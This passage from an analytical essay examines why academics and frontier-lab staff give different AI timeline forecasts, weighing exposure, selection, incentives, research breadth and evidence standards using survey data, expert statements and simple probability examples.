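An event like this could distinguish the exposure explanation from the alternatives. If people at frontier developers already knew about the stronger model, their April forecasts should have been higher than those of academics, and academics should have revised upwards more afterwards. The median for the whole panel cannot show whether that happened, because it combines industry professionals, academics and others, and does not separate out the people with access to frontier results.

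The surprise shows that a well-informed panel can underestimate short-run progress, but it doesn't show whether academics were further off than the rest. A fast start to the year is also weak evidence about HLMI, because a forecaster can raise an estimate for December and still think that wiring houses or running a laboratory will take decades to automate.

### Academics who changed their minds

Some prominent academics have publicly explained why they changed their forecasts. Geoffrey Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer thought so. In interviews that spring, he cited PaLM, a large Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny. Hinton was working part-time at Google when the company built PaLM, so at first sight he seems to have changed his forecast because of what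 he saw inside the company.

Yet Google had published examples of PaLM's explanations in April 2022, and any professor could have read them. Another reason Hinton gave was that digital models can share what they learn by copying numbers from one machine to another, which he had come to think might make them a better form of intelligence than the brain. Someone with no access to Google's models could have reached the same conclusion.

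Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal is closer to an ordinary academic, since he did not work for a frontier developer. In July 2023, he told a US Senate subcommittee that recent progress had led him and other leading researchers to revise their estimates for human-level AI. They had thought it was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades. He changed his mind after the release of models that anyone could use. This supports the idea that seeing capable models changes forecasts, but it also shows that an academic can see enough at a university to revise a forecast.

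LeCun is a counterexample. He argued in a 2022 paper that making language models bigger would not be enough for human-level intelligence, and he kept this view after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. As Meta's chief AI scientist, he had far better access to large models than nearly any professor. But he saw no reason to think that predicting text would teach a machine how the physical world works, and seeing models get better at predicting text would not necessarily give him one.

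These accounts show that seeing a new model can bring a forecast forward by decades and that years of access can leave a sceptic unmoved, but not how common either response is. Newspapers and Senate committees seek out famous scientists who have changed their minds, and a professor who tried GPT-4 and kept the same forecast rarely makes the news. People also can't reliably identify the causes of their own beliefs, especially in hindsight. Hinton and Bengio did not record precise probabilities before and after each new model, so nobody can tell how much of the change in their forecasts came from the models rather than from arguments, colleagues or growing concern about the risks.

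## What else could make academics more sceptical?

Academics could see less of what large models can do and also expect slower progress without the first causing the second. Optimists may prefer to work for AI companies. People's jobs may reward them for holding certain views. Academics may also know more about problems that scaling research leaves out, want stronger evidence, or have a different question in mind. The best-supported explanation is that optimists choose certain kinds of work, although nobody has tested this on frontier developers' staff.

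### Optimists may choose the companies

Someone who thinks AGI is ten years away has a much stronger reason to join a company trying to build it than someone who thinks it is a century away. The company's staff would then give earlier dates than the people who stayed in universities, even if nobody learned anything on the job.

The preference need not be strong. Suppose that one researcher in ten joins a frontier developer, and that keenness to join has a correlation of ρ with expecting fast progress. If both follow a normal distribution, the two groups' typical expected waits, *T*, differ by

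$$\ln\frac{T_{\text{stay}}}{T_{\text{join}}} = \rho\,\sigma\,(1.755+0.195)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the expected wait, which was about 1.3 in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues. The keenest tenth average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean for keenness, and everyone else averages 0.195 below it. With a correlation of only 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.76, so the people who stay expect to wait 2.1 times as long as those who join, for example 40 years rather than 19.

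The closest thing to a test comes from Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, who surveyed people at three conferences in the summer of 2018. Two of these, ICML and IJCAI, covered AI in general, and the third was about human-level AI (HLAI). The analysis covers up to 157 experts, 45 or fewer of them from HLAI. They said when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do a given share of the tasks people are paid for, using either many specialised systems or a single broad one. The researchers then ran regressions on the logarithm of each answer, adjusting for job, region and gender. If they used natural logarithms, their coefficients imply these differences in the expected wait:

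| What AI can do | HLAI attendees against the rest | Academics against founders | Academics against engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, many systems | 31% shorter | 62% longer | 12% shorter |
| 90% of tasks, many systems | 49% shorter | 2% longer | 34% shorter |
| 90% of tasks, one system | 50% shorter | 37% longer | 19% shorter |
| 99% of tasks, many systems | 46% shorter | 5% shorter | 11% longer |
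| 99% of tasks, one system | 54% shorter | 8% shorter | 2% longer |

HLAI attendees gave significantly earlier dates on every question except the one about half of all tasks, where the result was borderline. Academics' forecasts did not differ significantly from founders' or consistently from engineers'. Forecasts therefore varied more with the conference people chose to attend than with whether they worked in a university.

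The exposure explanation does not easily explain this. HLAI combined meetings on AGI, on designs inspired by biology and on joining neural networks to symbolic reasoning. Research on these subjects gives people little experience of large training runs, and the first scaling laws for language models came out two years later. Attendees still expected to wait about half as long as their colleagues for the more advanced systems.

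Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that HLAI attendees were less uncertain, because fewer years separated the dates to which they gave a 10% and a 90% chance. But the wait they expected was also shorter, by roughly the same proportion, so they were about as uncertain as everyone else relative to that wait. This fits a difference in optimism better than a difference in information. The attendees may also have thought about the question more. The sample is small, and conference, job, region and gender together explained at most 16% of the variation in dates.

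AI Impacts' older *Group Differences in AI Predictions* found a similar pattern in public predictions of human-level AI made since 2000. The median was 2033 for people working on AGI, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2031 for futurists. AI Impacts says better information or selection could explain such differences. The futurists' predictions make selection more plausible, since futurists presumably had less technical information than the other AI researchers, yet their median was 20 years earlier. However, the predictions span at least 12 years, and people who publish a date may not be typical of their group.

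The pattern also holds for people who are merely interested in AI. In a survey by Toby Walsh that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, 548 readers of an online article about a poker-playing AI gave a median date of 2039 for high-level machine intelligence. The median dates from Walsh's two groups of AI and robotics researchers were 2065 and 2061.

Researchers' views on current methods also vary more by research area than by sector. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* asked respondents how much they agreed, on a scale from one to five, that existing machine-learning approaches can produce AGI. Academics averaged 2.40 and industry staff 2.29, while AI safety researchers averaged 3.57. This may be partly because people who expect powerful AI from current methods have more reason to work on its safety. But the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of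 them from a single fellowship programme.

None of this measures who joins frontier developers. People also move for higher pay and more computing power, which could make the correlation with optimism weaker than 0.3. Selection can also begin with exposure to results about scale. A student might become an optimist by reading a scaling paper and then apply to OpenAI. Since the paper is public, though, being at a university would not keep her from reading it.

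### What each side stands to gain

Many AI company employees own shares whose value depends on high expectations of AI, and their employers need to attract investors and recruits. Academics may gain from scepticism, because if the field needed only bigger clusters, there would be less need for their grants and ideas.

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) opens with an example of how hard such motives are to judge. In 2017 the AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum said he took inspiration from backpropagation, the algorithm that works out how each parameter in a neural network should change. For decades it was attractive mathematics that accomplished little, until faster computers made it work. He hoped the same would happen with his and his students' research, but thought it might take another couple of decades. A professor in that position stands to gain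 if scaling isn't enough, but he may also have chosen his research because he had already concluded that it wasn't.

Academic careers do not always reward scepticism either. Klinger and colleagues cite an economic model in which researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology even when more variety would be better for society. Benchmarks add to these incentives. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) argues that they define progress narrowly but give quick feedback that is easy to interpret. A young academic who wants citations might do better by improving a language model's score than by explaining why language models will fail.

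Incentives can also affect what company staff say without changing what they believe. Klinger and colleagues report that Google opposed the publication of a paper on the risks of large language models and eventually dismissed Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two of its leading ethics researchers. A sceptical employee who knows this may keep quiet in public but answer an anonymous survey honestly. If company staff are exaggerating on purpose, they should therefore give later dates anonymously than they do publicly. Staff who have come to believe the company's claims would give the same date both times.

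Some of the people most exposed to scaling have doubts about it. *We've Crossed the AGI Humility Threshold* (Whatcott, 2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever as saying he does not think another hundredfold increase in scale would make everything different. He thinks the field is going back to "the age of research again, just with big computers".

Arguments from incentives fit a case like his too easily, because they can attribute his earlier enthusiasm to OpenAI's need for money and his later doubts to his new company's lack of it. A fairer test would be to predict in advance, for example, that employees with shares will forecast earlier dates than contractors who do the same work and see the same results.

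### What a wider range of work might teach

HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on whichever task takes longest:

$$T_{\text{HLMI}} = \max(T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n)$$

Suppose two researchers agree that AI will match people at programming in 2030, at running experiments in 2035 and at surgery in 2050. If they are asked when AI will match people at every task, the one who considers only programming and experiments will say 2035, while the other, who works with surgeons, will say 2050. Academics could therefore give later dates because they know about more of the difficult cases.

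Klinger and colleagues provide the best evidence that academic research covers more ground. They collected AI papers from a repository of 1.84 million articles, up to August 2020, and used a statistical model to sort the abstracts into topics. One of their three measures of diversity, the Rao–Stirling index, is essentially

$$D = \sum_{i \neq j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of a group's research on topic *i*, and $d_{ij}$ is larger when topics *i* and *j* rarely appear in the same paper. A group that splits its work equally between two unrelated topics ($d_{ij} = 1$) scores 0.5. If 90% of its work is on one of them, it scores 0.18. An equal split between two close topics ($d_{ij} = 0.2$) scores 0.1.

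When Klinger and colleagues drew repeated samples of 1,000 papers, those involving companies were less diverse on every measure. Companies did relatively more work on advertising, recommendation systems, reinforcement learning and using GPUs efficiently. Other organisations did more on medical scans, healthcare, law and ethics, and methods outside deep learning.

The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, adjusting for the number of papers each had published. Companies appeared less diverse in 15 of the 18 estimates, but only five of these were more than two standard errors from zero. Half of the models also include a separate term for each organisation, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of being a company because organisations rarely change type.

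The least diverse organisations in the study included MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford, alongside Google and Microsoft. If breadth makes people sceptical, researchers at these universities would expect faster progress than academics elsewhere. They probably also have more compute than most, so the same result would also follow from the exposure explanation.

A collection of papers can also cover many areas even if each of its writers works in only one. A hospital researcher who studies only brain scans adds to academia's diversity but may know no more about robots or law than an engineer at OpenAI does. Academia's breadth would affect academics' forecasts only if they learned from colleagues in other areas.

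Academics' knowledge can also go out of date. Klinger and colleagues list weaknesses that researchers had found in deep learning systems from before 2022, such as poor performance on data unlike the training data. Current models may still have some of these weaknesses but not others. In an interview for the master's dissertation *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016), a machine-learning researcher compared the popularity of neural networks to finding a hammer and then hitting everything with it, although "most things are not nails". Neural networks have since proved useful for far more things than many people expected in 2016.

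### Asking for better evidence

Academics may know about a company's result and not believe it. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined the claim in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. They found that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long. Google did not say how many attempts the agents had needed, and it did not check whether they had copied existing code, although simple operating systems are common student projects. Google also kept the prompt, code and logs private, so outsiders could not verify the claim.

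The effect on a forecast can be large. Suppose a professor gives a 20% chance that agents can reliably build complex software. If they can, Google will certainly have a success to announce. If they can't, it might still have a 50% chance of getting one by trying repeatedly. The announcement should then raise the professor's estimate to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 33\%$$

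If agents without the ability would pass an independent test only 5% of the time, a pass would raise the probability to 83%. A Google employee who has seen the failed attempts has evidence closer to this. The professor has heard the news but lacks the details that would make it convincing.

AI's history is another reason for academics to be cautious. In the 1980s, nearly every major American corporation reportedly had its own AI group and was using or investigating expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules and facts. By the 1990s, companies associated AI with hype and disappointment. Research has found that both academics and company researchers were still very aware of such cycles.

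But unproven claims may still be true. In the example, the announcement should still raise the professor's estimate from 20% to 33%. Someone who ignores every result until outsiders replicate it will react late each time a claim holds up. Kapoor and Narayanan avoided this mistake when they and their colleagues counted Google's experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck.

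### A sceptical case that accepts rapid progress

Other sceptics agree that AI is improving quickly but think its effects will take much longer to arrive. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan, a Princeton professor, and Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It predicts that major economic and social effects will take decades, because developers have to turn models into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* use programming as an example. Language models led to AI code editors, which let individuals create simple apps and may eventually lead to highly personalised software.

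Each step can be slow for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. In a companion essay from September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that hardly anyone was using reasoning models nearly a year after their release. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. They add that neither disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 nor a breakthrough the next day would be a reason to change one's mind about their argument.

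A person could know every unpublished result at OpenAI and still expect AI to be adopted slowly. If an academic and an engineer both expect AI to be capable of most office work by 2030, but one thinks adoption will take five years and the other 25, they will disagree by 20 years about when AI will do that work. This could explain much of the public argument between academics and companies. It should not affect forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is about what machines can do, unless respondents misread the question.

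One part of the argument does concern capability. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan says AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations, which limits how fast it can progress. Cotra asks whether models might instead transfer what they learn from subjects where data is easy to collect. Company staff may have better information about this than academics, since they can see whether transfer improves in their largest models. The case for slow progress therefore depends partly on scaling results.

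Much of the criticism compares the essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. According to *Lab vs. Life*, the main difference is where progress happens. In *AI 2027*, it happens largely inside a laboratory, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to depend on repeated feedback from real use. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, thinks it is crucial whether AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that improving an AI system's design would not remove obstacles outside the system, such as slow institutions.

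That reply works better for hospitals and courts than for cyberattacks. Responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. Thompson agrees that effects on jobs will be slow, citing ordinary economic growth and unemployment below 5%, but he is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Those economic figures would look the same whether AI is capable but slow to spread or not yet capable enough.

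*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, accepts that benchmarks can mislead, that models are unreliable and that adoption takes time, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to understate AI's impact. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* objects to the name because its writer understands Narayanan to expect gradual progress towards something very like AGI over the next few decades, and doesn't consider that normal. On that reading, his dates may not be far from those AI researchers give in surveys. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an account of a debate with Kapoor, reports that Eli Lifland, another co-author of *AI 2027*, conceded that Kapoor's prediction was plausible.

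### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about four groups whose forecasts someone could measure:

| Explanation | Researchers who move to frontier developers | Academics with large compute | Industry researchers elsewhere | Everyone after a major public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Dates become earlier after the move | Earlier dates than other academics | Much like academics | Outsiders revise more than insiders, so the gap narrows |
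| Selection | Dates were already early before the move | No effect, unless optimists seek out compute | Like academics, if optimists mainly join frontier developers | Both revise, and the gap remains |
| Incentives | Dates become earlier, especially in public and for people with shares | Little effect, unless a company pays for the compute | Earlier than academics, if the employer profits from AI | The gap remains |
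| Breadth | Dates become earlier slowly, as people's work narrows | Earlier only if their work is narrower | Depends on the range of their work | Small revisions by people who work on tasks the model can't do |
| Standards of evidence | Dates become earlier once people can check results | Earlier only where they can test claims themselves | Much like academics | Large revisions, because anyone can test the model |

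Nobody has published forecasts from the same researchers before and after they joined a frontier developer. The closest evidence on academics with large compute comes from Gelles and colleagues, who found that heavy compute users give compute more credit for progress, but this is an opinion about what causes progress rather than a forecast of when it will happen.

Researchers have more data on industry staff outside frontier developers, who probably make up most of the industry respondents in the surveys. Their forecast dates do not clearly differ from academics'. This is consistent with exposure, and also with selection if optimists go mainly to the frontier developers. It counts against the idea that working for any company makes people much more optimistic.

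The 13-year shift in HLMI forecasts after ChatGPT's release is partial evidence of how forecasts change after a major public release. It fits both the exposure explanation and the idea that academics wait for evidence they can test, because the release gave them something new to see and test. Selection and incentives do not explain the shift, but they could still explain a gap between academic and industry forecasts that existed before and after it. The surveys do not show whether that gap narrowed.

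Several explanations can be true at once. Suppose academics who stay in universities consistently expect HLMI in 40 years, while those who leave for a frontier developer expect it in 30 years when asked before the move and in 24 when asked a year after it. Selection would account for ten years of the 16-year gap. The other six could come from seeing unpublished results, owning company shares, having new colleagues or doing a narrower range of work. Comparing employees who have similar shareholdings but different access to unpublished results would help to separate the effect of seeing those results from the effect of financial incentives.

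Exposure and standards of evidence are harder to separate, because academics who see the logs behind a new result both learn about it and have more reason to believe it. An experiment could give some academics only a company's headline claim and others the claim with its logs and failed attempts. If academics are sceptical mainly because they haven't heard about the results, the headline claim alone should change their forecasts. If they are sceptical because they don't trust the claims, only the group with the logs should change their forecasts much.
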